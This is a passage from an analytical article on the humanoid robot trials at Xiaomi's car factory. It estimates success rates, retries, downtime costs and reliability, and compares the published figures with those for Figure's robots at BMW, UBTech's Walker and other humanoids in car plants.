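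The plant could also let the floors go and repair them later, which keeps the station running but creates a backlog. Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, "Keep the Line Running" Is Still the Message* (2026) describes a truck plant in Sterling Heights that had to stop entirely to work through trucks it had already built wrong. At five minutes per repair, a shift's 37 faulty floors would take one worker about three hours. Each repair might well take longer once other parts cover the nut.

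### Someone standing by

If a helper reseats every bad nut before the cycle ends, the line loses no cars. At 30 seconds each, 37 failures add up to 19 minutes of work, or 4% of the shift. But nobody can predict when the failures will occur, so the helper has to stay nearby for all eight hours. At the March rate, the robots would fail in two consecutive cycles three or four times per shift on average.

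The helper also has little time to get there. If the robots finish placing the nuts after 50 seconds and the station detects a fault immediately, at most 26 seconds remain, and the tightening unit may need some of that time. The bad nut may be on the far side of the casting. If safety rules require both robots to stop while a person reaches in, the robots can't continue with the next floor until the helper steps back.

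Toyota accepts this kind of waiting as part of the team leader's job. According to Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026), team leaders are supposed to be available when the process needs support, not busy producing parts every second. When there are no calls, they investigate what caused the earlier ones. An engineer at Xiaomi's nut station could do the same and use the failures to improve the robots. That makes sense for a trial, but keeping an engineer there would be expensive in regular production.

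The cost falls if one helper looks after several stations. Suppose there were five robot stations close together, all with the same success rate. Two or more would need help during the same cycle this often:

| Success rate at each station | Cycles per shift with more than one call |
|---|---|
| 90.2% | 30 |
| 98% | 1 or 2 |
| 99% | fewer than 1 |

At the March rate, the helper would have to deal with two bad floors at once about every 15 minutes, and one of them would often have to wait. At the July rate, sharing a helper becomes practical. Xiaomi could not have shared a helper in March, when it published results for only one robot station.

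### Would a second attempt solve the problem?

A retry by the robot would need no helper. One independent retry after each failure would raise the March success rate to about 99%, leaving about four failures per shift, the same as with human workers. The rate could rise further because usually only one of the two robots has to try again. If each robot fails 5% of the time and retries only its own failures, both sides are correct in 99.5% of cycles, leaving two failures per shift.

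Both figures assume that a second attempt always fits into the cycle and that it is as likely to succeed as the first. If either is only partly true, the gain shrinks quickly:

success rate with a retry = 90.2% + 9.8% × share of failures with time for a retry × chance that the retry works

| Failures with time for a retry | Chance that the retry works | Success rate | Failures per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
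| All | 90.2% | 99.0% | 4 |
| All | 50% | 95.1% | 19 |
| Half | 90.2% | 94.6% | 20 |
| Half | 50% | 92.7% | 28 |

To reach 99%, retries would have to rescue nine out of ten failures.

The robot may not have time for a second attempt. If it has to fetch a new nut, the second attempt takes about as long as the first, so each can take at most 38 seconds, and less once tightening time is counted. The robot also has to detect the mistake first, and a nut that is only slightly loose may feel properly seated.

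A second attempt is also likely to be harder than the first. If the robot misses the pin, the pin stays empty and the robot can try again with a new nut. But if the nut has jammed, the robot must first pull it off the pin against the magnet's force. And if the casting or the fixture is out of position, the next nut will probably fail the same way.

The most serious doubt is that the 90.2% probably already includes corrected placements, as ChinaEVHome's picture captions suggest. The remaining 9.8% would then be cases where correction failed or there was no time for it.

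In the extreme case, the robots had already retried every failure once. If each attempt had the same, independent chance of success, only 69% of first attempts would have succeeded, because 0.31 × 0.31 is about 0.098. Another retry would raise the success rate to 97%, not 99%, and leave about 12 failures per shift. The actual rate would probably be between 97% and 99%, because a small adjustment to a nut already on the pin is not a complete second attempt.

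In November's eight-hour run, the robots reinserted stuck parts without help. But Gasgoo reports that they were sorting console covers, so the result does not show how often they could free a jammed nut.

### Faults that leave the station

So far, the calculations have assumed that the station detects every failure. If it detects 99% of them, the March rate leads to this many escapes:

98,000 per million × 1% = 980 per million

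About one floor in 1,000 would leave the station with an undetected fault, or one every two to three shifts. The figure would be one in 5,000 at the July rate and one in 10,000 at the workers' rate.

Xiaomi delivered 100,975 cars in the third quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *小米三季度营收1072亿元，汽车业务收入超239亿元、交付超10万辆* (2026). If all of their floors had passed through a nut station that detected 99% of faults, about 99 would have left it with a hidden fault at the March rate, 20 at the July rate and 10 with human workers. Later inspections could still find some of these faults. The numbers are hypothetical because Xiaomi has not published a detection rate or reported any such faults.

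A single detection rate also doesn't show which faults the station misses. Suppose it catches 99.9% of obvious failures, such as missing nuts, but only 95% of subtle ones, such as badly seated nuts, and that one failure in five is subtle. It would still catch about 99% overall, but more than nine in ten of the failures it missed would be subtle. The plant would need a better check for loose and crooked nuts, since improving the sensor that detects missing ones would hardly help.

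Adding a different kind of check can greatly reduce the number of undetected failures. If the first check misses 1% of failures and the second misses 10% of those, undetected failures at the March rate fall from 980 per million to 98. This works only if the two checks tend to miss different failures. A nut that sits a fraction of a millimetre too high, for example, might get past both a camera and the tightening tool.

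Stricter checks also reject more good floors. If a sensor wrongly rejected 1% of correctly placed nut pairs, it would cause between three and four false alarms per shift, which would hardly matter among 37 real failures. But at the workers' success rate, about half of all alarms would be false, and people might start to ignore them.

### What stoppages do to the labour saving

Robots that loaded the nuts perfectly would save between half an hour and three hours of human work per shift, depending on the number of nuts. Even a short stoppage can cost more than that work is worth.

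Siemens' *The True Cost of Downtime 2024* (2024) gives the highest estimate of the cost of a stoppage, at $2.3 million an hour for a large car plant, or more than $600 a second. Siemens counts lost revenue, wages for idle staff, repairs, emergency parts and contract penalties. At that price, the 47 minutes of delay at the March rate would cost $1.8 million per shift, and the 10 minutes at the July rate nearly $370,000.

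Siemens sells software for preventing breakdowns, so it has an interest in reporting a high figure. The report's data come from 181 online interviews across four industries, collected up to March 2023. The average plant surveyed had 25 incidents a month and took 81 minutes to recover from each, whereas the nut station would have dozens of very short delays per shift.

Siemens' figure is the right order of magnitude for revenue, based on a rough check against Xiaomi's own results. The company's car and AI segment took in 23.9 billion yuan in the third quarter, which is at most 237,000 yuan per car delivered. At 47 cars an hour, a complete stop would hold up about 11 million yuan of sales per hour, or around $1.6 million at seven yuan to the dollar. The actual loss would be smaller, since a plant doesn't use up materials for cars it hasn't built and may be able to build them later.

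Building them later requires spare hours, and Xiaomi may have few because demand is so high. One line at 76 seconds per car would need about 2,130 hours to build the third quarter's deliveries, or 23 hours a day. 凤凰网 reports that deliveries passed 50,000 in October, but such a line could build only about 35,000 cars in a month even if it never stopped. Unless many of those cars came from stock, Xiaomi must have had more than one line or a faster pace by then.

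Much lower estimates of the cost of downtime lead to the same conclusion about labour. ABB's *Industrial downtime costs up to $500,000 per hour* found that 83% of decision makers surveyed across several industries put the cost at $10,000 an hour or more. At $10,000 an hour, a lost cycle of 76 seconds costs $211. Even at a deliberately high wage of $50 an hour, three hours of labour would cost $150. Losing one cycle per shift would therefore cancel the entire labour saving, and at March's failure rate the station would have had about 37 failures per shift.

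A plant manager would therefore pay someone to stand by. At the same generous wage, a helper costs $400 per shift, less than the cost of two lost cycles at the low estimate. But the helper would work eight hours to back up robots that take over at most three hours of work. Section 4's estimate allows for one person loading the nuts on both sides, so the helper could possibly do the whole job without the robots.

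The robots would save labour only if the helper could do other work between calls. The saving would then depend on how much time people spent on failures beyond the four per shift that human workers would cause anyway. At the March rate, there would be about 33 of these additional failures per shift, and the robots would save labour only if each took less than about one minute to deal with, assuming one nut on each side, or about five minutes, assuming three. At the July rate, there would be only about four, so each could take between 8 and 47 minutes before the saving disappeared.

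## Can the robots keep up for a whole shift?

The March trial lasted three hours, less than half of an eight-hour shift. In November, two of Xiaomi's robots worked for eight hours with breaks for charging, but they were sorting plastic covers in another workshop. Xiaomi has not reported a full shift at the nut station.

A robot may break down before the shift ends, or it may keep working but get worse at the job. TechRepublic raised the second possibility in March, when it wrote that a factory needs a machine that works the same at hour three as it did at minute one. Xiaomi's 90.2% figure averages all three hours, so it can't be used to tell whether the robots got worse over time.

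Hourly figures would hardly have shown whether the robots were getting worse, because there were only about 14 failures. About half the time, chance alone would split them at least as unevenly as three in the first hour, four in the second and seven in the third.

### Mean time between failures and availability

Engineers describe breakdowns with two averages. Mean time between failures (MTBF) is how long a machine runs before it breaks down, and mean time to repair (MTTR) is how long it then takes to get it working again. Together they give the machine's availability, the share of planned production time in which it is able to work:

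availability = MTBF ÷ (MTBF + MTTR)

If a robot runs for an average of four hours between breakdowns and each repair takes 10 minutes, it would be available 240 ÷ (240 + 10), or 96%, of the time. The nut station needs both robots, so if they break down independently, the station would be available 0.96 × 0.96, or 92%, of the time. It would miss about 30 of the 379 floors in a shift, before counting any misplaced nuts.

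A robot that broke down only every 40 hours but took 100 minutes to repair would also have an availability of 96%. However, a ten-minute stock of finished floors would cover a short stoppage but not a 100-minute one.

Xiaomi does not seem to have published the robots' mean time between failures (MTBF). In March, Lei said only that it was steadily improving, according to TechNode and Zhang and Xing. Humanoid.guide notes that the July update also left out uptime.

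A figure for mean time between failures (MTBF) would mean little without a definition of failure. If every misplaced nut counted as a failure, the station's MTBF would have been about 13 minutes in March and 63 minutes in July, assuming the same pace. Lei listed the success rate as a separate indicator, so by failures he probably meant faults that stop the robot.

Even a run without any breakdown says little about the MTBF. The table shows how often a station would get through three or eight hours, assuming that breakdowns happen at random and at a constant rate:

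| MTBF of the station | Chance of 3 hours without a breakdown | Chance of 8 hours without a breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 37% | 7% |
| 8 hours | 69% | 37% |
| 24 hours | 88% | 72% |
| 100 hours | 97% | 92% |

The rule of three applies to hours as well as attempts. If nothing broke down in March, the trial showed with 95% confidence only that the station's mean time between failures (MTBF) was above one hour. Eight hours without a breakdown would raise that lower bound to 2 hours and 40 minutes. To show an MTBF above 100 hours with the same confidence, Xiaomi would need 300 hours without a breakdown, or about 38 eight-hour shifts.

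### Covers and boxes in July

The November run took place at a station Xiaomi first presented in July. The robots there handle side covers for the centre console, the unit between the front seats. A robot takes a cover from a bin, turns round and pushes it into a narrow slot in a rack. According to 辛, the factory's computer system specifies which cover to take and which slot to use, so the robot doesn't have to read a paper list.

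The covers are long pieces of soft plastic that bend and slip in the hand, and a small misalignment makes them catch in the slot. In July the robots succeeded in 90% of attempts. Xiaomi also released 15 minutes of uncut video, in which a robot put one hand on the edge of the bin to steady itself while reaching for the covers at the far end.

Fifteen minutes is a short sample. If each car needs two covers and the station kept up with the line's fastest pace, it would have handled about 24 covers in that time. At a 90% success rate, two or three of them would fail on average. Even with uncut footage, a company can choose to show a 15-minute stretch that went well.

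The robots' other new job at Xiaomi in July was folding empty parts boxes for return, also with a 90% success rate. One robot set a box down in front of a second robot, which folded it. The two shared their status through the factory's system because a delay by the first would leave the second idle.

### Eight hours in November

On 3 November Xiaomi announced that its robots had attempted an eight-hour run for the first time. Lei wrote that they had met the cover station's production needs for the full day, according to 中财网's *小米机器人首次挑战8小时稳定作业 机器人应用加速落地* (2026). Gasgoo called the run an initial validation of the robots' abilities on a production line.

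Two full-size humanoids worked in parallel, according to QbitAI. Driverless carts brought the covers. When the robots finished a batch, the cart left and an empty one replaced it without anyone pressing a button. If a cover jammed, the robot pulled it back a little, changed the angle of its wrist and pushed it in again.

*Quem precisa de trabalhadores?* (Neto, 2026) describes how a robot with a humanoid upper body on a wheeled base drove over to help the humanoids recover a cover that had fallen on the floor. According to QbitAI, it interrupted its own work to do so. At a station without such a robot, a person would probably have had to pick up the part.

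Safety staff stood by throughout and, according to QbitAI, never had to step in. QbitAI's report is openly enthusiastic about Xiaomi, and the company's video is a poor way to check it because Xiaomi sped up the footage 10 to 100 times. At the highest speed, someone who stepped in for 30 seconds would be on screen for 0.3 seconds.

Neto points out that Xiaomi did not publish the number of covers, the success rate or the number of interventions. The July figure of 90% is therefore still the latest success rate for this station.

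The statement about the full day's needs is the only indication of pace, and it is vague. QbitAI says the run covered one whole shift, but the plant probably operates much longer than eight hours a day. With two covers per car and 379 cars in a shift, the robots would have sorted 758 covers, with each robot sorting one every 76 seconds. They would have needed to sort fewer if the line ran more slowly or if other stations also sorted covers.

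If the robots did sort 758 covers and still failed 10% of the time, they would have got about 76 wrong. Staff would have had to correct these, or the racks would have reached the line with gaps and mistakes. So if staff really never stepped in, the success rate had probably risen well above 90% by November.

The number of attempts Xiaomi made also matters, because a station with an MTBF of only three hours would get through eight hours about once in 14 tries. Lei called this the first attempt at eight hours. If he meant that literally, no failed runs came before it.

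### Why the nut station is a different test

The eight-hour run doesn't show that the robots could keep up the three-hour nut task for eight hours, because they handled a different part in a different workshop. The March trial may also have used different hardware, since Phoenix's technology channel reports that the robots in the eight-hour run were a new generation.

Timing is also stricter at the nut station, where each floor has to be ready within 76 seconds. At the cover station the robots fill racks, so a robot that spends two minutes on one cover can catch up on the next few, as long as the rack is full when the line needs it. One robot can also fill the racks alone for a while, whereas the nut station needs a robot on each side of the floor.

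The run suggests that the robots' hardware and software can last a shift of fairly light work. It doesn't show that they could seat nuts correctly for that long, because a small loss of precision matters more when placing a nut on a magnetic pin than when putting a soft cover in a slot.

### Batteries and charging

The counter in Xiaomi's video stops at 8 hours and 5 minutes, and Neto reports two breaks for charging. *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026) cites a post on the Japanese blogging platform note, according to which the breaks came after 3 hours and 2 minutes and after 6 hours and 3 minutes. Xiaomi did not explain how it kept the batteries charged.

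If those times are right, the robots worked for about three hours per charge, which is also how long the March trial lasted. Xiaomi may have stopped the trial because the batteries were running low, but it gave no reason for the three-hour length, and a robot that stays in one place could also run on power from a cable.

QbitAI writes that when a robot's battery ran low, it walked to the charger by itself while the other took over, so the station kept working. This is hard to reconcile with only two breaks, because two robots that took turns and each needed charging every three hours would have needed four in eight hours. Perhaps the post lists the breaks of only one robot, or both charged together and the station stopped. If each robot charged only once, one of them worked for six hours before its break.

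The robots at the nut station could not take turns charging, because car floors would get nuts on only one side while one robot was away. If charging took 30 minutes, the station would miss about 24 floors per break and 47 in a shift with two breaks. That is more than the 37 floors the robots would fail on at the March success rate.

A third robot could fill in. If each robot works for three hours per charge, three robots can keep two at their posts all the time, provided that charging takes no more than 90 minutes:

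3 × 180 ÷ (180 + 90) = 2

The plant would then have three robots doing a job that takes people between half an hour and three hours per shift. It wouldn't need the third robot if the robots ran on power cables or had batteries that staff could swap in a couple of minutes. A cable would be awkward at the cover station, where the robots move about more.

### Heat and worn hands

An electric motor heats up whenever it pushes against a load, even if nothing moves, so a robot heats its motors just by standing still with an arm stretched out. A motor's force is roughly proportional to its current, and the heat in its windings is roughly proportional to the square of the current, so gripping twice as hard produces about four times as much heat. If a motor gets too hot, the robot has to reduce its power or pause.

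Small motors, such as those in a robot's hand, usually reach a steady temperature well within three hours. The March trial was therefore a better test of heat than of wear, although a die-casting workshop may be much hotter in summer. In November, the charging breaks would also have given the motors time to cool.

Wear takes far longer to appear. If each robot placed one nut per cycle in March, its hand picked up about 142 nuts. In a year of 250 single-shift days, it would pick up about 95,000, or 284,000 with three nuts per cycle. eWeek wrote in March that nobody outside Xiaomi knew how the robots would perform under wear and tear, among other conditions. Longer tests are feasible, since the Chinese company AgiBot ran eight robots around the clock on a tablet production line from 23 to 28 June, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026).

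Worn fingertips could lower the success rate long before a hand breaks. The edges of the steel nuts would rub on the fingertips at every grasp. TacRefineNet, Xiaomi's method for correcting a grasp by touch, compares the pressure on the fingertips with a stored pattern. If a fingertip wears down, the same nut in the same position produces a different pattern, and the software may adjust a grasp that was already good.

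The covers are softer, but a robot that leans on the edge of a bin puts part of its weight on its hand. QbitAI also mentions suction cups that slipped in the November run, which suggests the robots did not hold the covers with fingers alone. If so, the run is even weaker evidence of how long the fingers would last at the nut station.

The hand that Xiaomi presented in October has 26 motors, according to the Portuguese site that published Neto's report. Two robots with two of these hands each would have 104. If each motor lasted 10,000 hours on average and any failure stopped the station, a failed hand motor would stop it about every 96 hours, or once every 12 eight-hour shifts.

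## How do other humanoid robots in car factories compare?

Of the main companies testing humanoids in car plants, only Xiaomi has published a measured success rate for a job on the line. The others have published targets, running totals or a rough comparison with human workers. The closest counterpart to Xiaomi's robots is Figure 02, a robot from the Californian company Figure AI. Figure 02 loaded sheet metal at a BMW plant in 2025. It worked about 400 times as many hours as Xiaomi's robots did in March, but Figure AI did not publish how often it put the parts in the right place.

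### Figure 02 at BMW

Figure 02 worked in the body shop of BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. It took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed three at a time on a welding fixture, where ordinary industrial robots welded them. As at Xiaomi's nut station, the humanoid supplied the parts and a fixed machine joined them.

Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of running time, 90,000 parts and 30,000 cars over an 11-month project with ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. The robot took about 1.2 million steps, or roughly 40 per car, whereas Xiaomi's robots stood in one place.

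The running time equals 125 ten-hour shifts, or 25 working weeks. So the robot did regular shift work for a little over half of the 11 months, which fits Figure's mention of six months of daily running. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports that two robots took part. Two robots working full shifts side by side for six months would have run for about 2,500 hours in total, so they probably took turns at one post.

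Figure judged the robot by three measures, each with a target:

- **Cycle time:** 84 seconds in total, including 37 seconds to load the parts after the fixture's door opens
- **Placement accuracy:** all three parts loaded correctly in more than 99% of cycles per shift
- **Interventions:** no occasions per shift when a person has to pause or reset the robot.

These are targets, and Assembly Magazine points out that Figure did not share data on how well the robots met them. Figure writes that "every intervention logged" helped it improve its designs, which suggests that people had to step in at least sometimes.

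The targets are still useful because they separate loading time from total cycle time. A robot that met them would load three parts in 37 seconds, or about 12 seconds per part. Xiaomi published only the 76-second pace of its line, so the loading time for its robots is unknown.

Figure's totals allow a rough check on the pace:

1,250 hours ÷ 30,000 cars = 150 seconds per car

That is nearly twice the 84-second target. At 84 seconds per cycle, the robot could have loaded parts for about 53,600 cars in the same time. It may not have been that slow, because the running time seems to cover whole shifts, which would include breaks and waiting for the line. People may also have loaded some of the cars. Still, the totals don't show that the robot met its target.

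In February 2026 BMW Group called the project a success that had delivered "measurable added value", without giving a measurement. It also said the robot placed parts to the millimetre, while Figure gives the tolerance as 5 mm. BMW found that the move from the laboratory to the plant went faster than expected, and that movements trained in the laboratory soon worked reliably in shifts. Lei, by contrast, described production takt as a chasm between the laboratory and the factory. The 5 mm tolerance may have made BMW's move easier.

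Figure's project ran long enough to expose a weak part, which Xiaomi's three hours of nut loading could hardly have done. The forearm was the most common source of hardware failures, which Figure attributes to the tight space, the heat and the need for three directions of movement. For its next robot, Figure removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist. It describes the hardware failures as "minimal" but gives no count, so nobody outside the company can calculate a mean time between failures.

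### Figure 03 and the move to sorting

In June 2026, BMW announced the first job at Spartanburg for the successor, Figure 03. The robot does a logistics task called sequencing, which means putting parts in the order the assembly line will need them. According to Torka in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot picks them out and places them in a trolley. It then takes the trolley to a collection point, from which an automated vehicle carries the parts to the assembly workers.

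The job resembles Xiaomi's cover station more than its nut station. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* calls the work a first demonstration and gives no cycle time, success rate or intervention count. In Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*, a BMW spokesperson said the company was still validating the application and gathering experience, and was not announcing how many robots it might use. The robot can work for four to five hours, then a second one can take over while it charges.

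Ulrich Wieland, who runs production control and logistics at BMW's American manufacturing arm, told the New York Times in August that the robots are "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). He gave no number but said development was moving quickly. Xiaomi has not compared its own robots with people as directly.

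Other carmakers have chosen similar work for humanoids. Mercedes is testing robots from the American company Apptronik for sorting and handling components, and Hyundai plans to have its robots organise parts for human assembly workers. Sorting suits a humanoid because even a slow robot can work ahead of the line, so one late part doesn't have to stop production. The parts also arrive in varying positions, which is difficult for a machine that repeats a fixed path. Figure claims that fixed automation can't do this job at all.

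Ben Armstrong of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is more sceptical about humanoids in factories. He told the New York Times that they can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler machines could do many repetitive jobs more cheaply. His criticism applies more to Xiaomi's nut station than to sequencing. Carscoops also quotes Sterling Anderson, General Motors' product chief, who sees a use for robot hands in a factory but doubts that robots need legs. GM is testing robots that have arms and hands but don't walk.

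### UBTech's comparison with people

UBTech, a Chinese robot maker, has published the only numerical comparison of a humanoid's productivity with a person's. In January 2026 its chief brand officer, Michael Tam, said that the Walker S2 robot was 30–50% as productive as a person. At that rate, the robot takes 2 to 3.3 times as long to produce the same output. *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans* (Ngo, 2026), whose headline uses the top of the range, reports that the figure applied only to certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and quality control.

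UBTech hopes its robots will reach 80% of human efficiency by 2027, according to The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026). A robot would then need 75 minutes to do what a person does in an hour. At the time of Tam's interview, a person also had to change the robot's hand when it switched tasks. UBTech hoped to solve this during 2026 with a hand that could do several jobs.

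Tam did not say which factories UBTech's 30–50% figure came from. The range probably describes the robot in general, since stacking boxes and quality control are not specific to cars. Earlier Walker robots have worked at the car plants of BYD, Geely, Zeekr and two of Volkswagen's Chinese joint ventures, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China.

A robot as slow as UBTech's could still keep up at Xiaomi's nut station if the pins were free for long enough. By the earlier estimate, a person needs at most 14 seconds to place three nuts. A robot working at 30% of a person's speed would need at most 47 seconds, well within the 76-second cycle.

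### Robots that have yet to prove themselves on a line

He Xiaopeng, chairman of XPeng, another Chinese electric-car maker, said in November 2025 that the company's humanoids had worn out quickly when tightening screws in factory tests, according to GMT8 Press' *He Xiaopeng responds to the commercial landing scene of humanoid robots* (2025). XPeng did not publish how long the robots lasted. Xiaomi's nut task does not put the load of tightening on its robots.

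The chairman also said that a robot hand cost as much as employing a worker for several years. Suppose that a hand costs three years' pay and each of Xiaomi's two robots used one such hand. The robots would take over at most three hours of work in an eight-hour shift, so on a single shift it would take 16 years for the labour saved to pay for the hands alone:

2 × 3 ÷ (3/8) = 16

Xiaomi's hands may be cheaper, and mass production should lower the price. XPeng opened a production line for its own humanoid, IRON, in September 2026. More than 80% of the line's core processes are automated, but the efficiency and cost of mass production are still unproven, according to TechNode's *XPeng puts humanoid robot production line into operation* (2026). XPeng then planned to send the first robots to its own stores and campuses and begin sales in 2027, Electrek (2026) reported. That plan fits its chairman's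 view that turning screws in factories is not the best use for the robots.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, once predicted that the company would build roughly 10,000 of its Optimus humanoids in a year, but admitted in January 2026 that none was yet doing useful work, according to Electrek. Tesla has since stopped making two car models at part of its California factory to make room for Optimus production, Carscoops reports. Live Science's *Eerily humanlike AI-powered robot enters mass production in China* reports that Optimus has been delayed four times since 2022 and has not entered mass production. None of these reports gives a pace or success rate for Optimus in a Tesla plant.

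BMW's second humanoid project, at its plant in Leipzig, Germany, uses Hexagon Robotics' AEON, which has a human-like upper body but moves on wheels. BMW tested it there briefly in December 2025 and planned another test from April 2026 before a full pilot in the summer. dpa-AFX's *BMW erprobt humanoide Roboter in Produktion* (2026) reported in June that the pilot had started, in battery assembly and component production.

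Hexagon Robotics says in *New milestone with BMW Group* (12 June 2026) that AEON had begun production tasks in the plant, but that battery assembly had not yet moved there from an "Innovation Garage". Hexagon planned to deploy the robot in production by the end of 2026. Neither company gave a cycle time or success rate in these announcements.

### The published figures side by side

A blank cell means the company published no figure for that task. The table includes Xiaomi's eight-hour run because it is the only case with a count of interventions.

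| Robot | Task | Precision required | Duration | Cycle time | Success rate | Interventions | Source date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | Placing nuts on pins | | 3 hours | 76 s (takt time) | 90.2% | | March 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Placing nuts on pins | | | | 98% | | July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Sorting console covers | | 15-minute video | | 90% | | July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Sorting console covers | | 8 hours | | | 0 | November 2026 |
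| Figure 02, BMW | Loading sheet metal | 5 mm | 1,250+ hours | 84 s (target) | >99% (target) | 0 per shift (target) | Assembly Magazine, November 2025 |
| Figure 03, BMW | Sequencing parts | | | | | | Torka, June 2026 |
| UBTech Walker S2 | Stacking boxes, quality control | | | | | | Ngo, January 2026 |
| XPeng | Tightening screws | | | | | | GMT8 Press, November 2025 |
| Tesla Optimus | | | | | | | Electrek, September 2026 |
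| AEON, BMW | Component production, batteries | | | | | | Hexagon Robotics, June 2026 |

UBTech's 30–50% is missing because productivity is neither a cycle time nor a success rate.

### Why the rows can't be ranked

The tasks require very different accuracy. Suppose a robot places parts within 5 mm of the target, in one direction, 99% of the time, and its errors follow a bell curve centred on the target. The standard deviation of its errors is then:

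5 ÷ 2.58 ≈ 1.9 mm

If the same robot had to be accurate to within 1 mm, it would succeed only about 39% of the time, and about 20% of the time at 0.5 mm. A robot that met Figure's 99% target could therefore fail most of the time at a tighter tolerance.

Xiaomi has not published a tolerance for the nut, and its robots can correct a poor start rather than depend on aim alone, so the calculation doesn't predict how Figure 02 would do at the nut station. Sorting adds a different difficulty, because the robot has to find and grasp a part that may be partly hidden or turned the wrong way before placing it.

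The companies also count attempts differently. Figure's target requires all three parts to be right, while Xiaomi's measure requires both sides to be right. If each of Xiaomi's robots placed one nut and the two were equally reliable, one can convert Xiaomi's rates into the equivalent for three parts:

March: 0.902^(3/2) ≈ 85.7%

July: 0.98^(3/2) ≈ 97.0%

The conversion makes Xiaomi's results look worse, although the robots' performance is the same. In the other direction, Figure's target of 99% success for three parts allows about one error in 300 parts. Xiaomi's robots in July would get about one nut in 100 wrong. If each robot placed three nuts per cycle, however, its error rate would also be about one in 300, and Xiaomi would already have matched Figure's target per part.

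It is also unclear what counts as a correct placement. Xiaomi probably counted corrected placements as correct, and Figure doesn't say whether it does the same for a cycle in which the robot drops a part and picks it up again within the time limit.

Productivity depends on the station as well as the robot, because a fixed takt time limits the output of even the fastest worker. In March the robots completed about 90 good floors per 100 cycles, compared with about 99 for workers, so the station produced 91% as many good floors per hour with robots as with people. By July the figure was 99%, assuming the same pace. Both figures are far above UBTech's 30–50%, even though Xiaomi's robots may have taken several times as long as a person to place each nut.

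Stacking boxes has no such limit, because a faster worker stacks more. If UBTech measured the Walker at a job like this, its result reflects a difference in speed that a fixed takt would hide. The Walker could score much higher at Xiaomi's nut station, and Xiaomi's robots much lower at stacking boxes.

Figure 02 completed about 30,000 cycles, while Xiaomi's March success rate rests on only about 142 attempts. If Figure had measured a 99% success rate over 30,000 cycles, the margin of error from chance alone would be only about 0.1 percentage points either way. But Figure has not published a measured rate, so outsiders can learn more from Xiaomi's results despite the small sample.

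### Xiaomi's position in March and since

Other humanoids had worked in car plants before March 2026, and Figure 02 had already finished a much longer project. Xiaomi's trial added a success rate for a task with a tight fit, along with the pace of the line. In the same quarter, UBTech said its best robot was at most half as productive as a human, and Musk conceded that Optimus was not doing useful work. Compared with those two robots, Xiaomi's did respectably in the nut trial.

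Xiaomi's trial was not clearly the best one. On the three-part measure, Figure 02 would have beaten Xiaomi's March rate with any success rate above about 86%, again assuming one nut on each side. BMW ran Figure 02 for about six months and then brought in its successor, so it may well have done better than that. The sheet-metal task was also more forgiving, so even a higher rate would be hard to interpret. But Xiaomi's robots failed about ten times as often as Figure's target for the BMW project allowed.

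Since then Xiaomi has shown more improvement than the others, partly because it keeps publishing numbers. Its nut station figures, which rose to 98%, are the only published before-and-after comparison for a humanoid at the same job in a car plant. Companies that don't publish results may have improved just as much.

Most of the other projects are still pilots. BMW considers Figure 03 slower than people a year after its predecessor was loading parts for the X3, although the new job involves more varied movements. Carmakers have mostly chosen to have robots sort and deliver parts rather than do work tied to each cycle of the line. Xiaomi's robots have done both, but their longest run was at the cover station, where the timing is looser.

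No one has published a measured pace, success rate and number of interventions from the same long run for any of these robots. Figure tracked all three measures at Spartanburg, so it could probably supply them for about 125 shifts.
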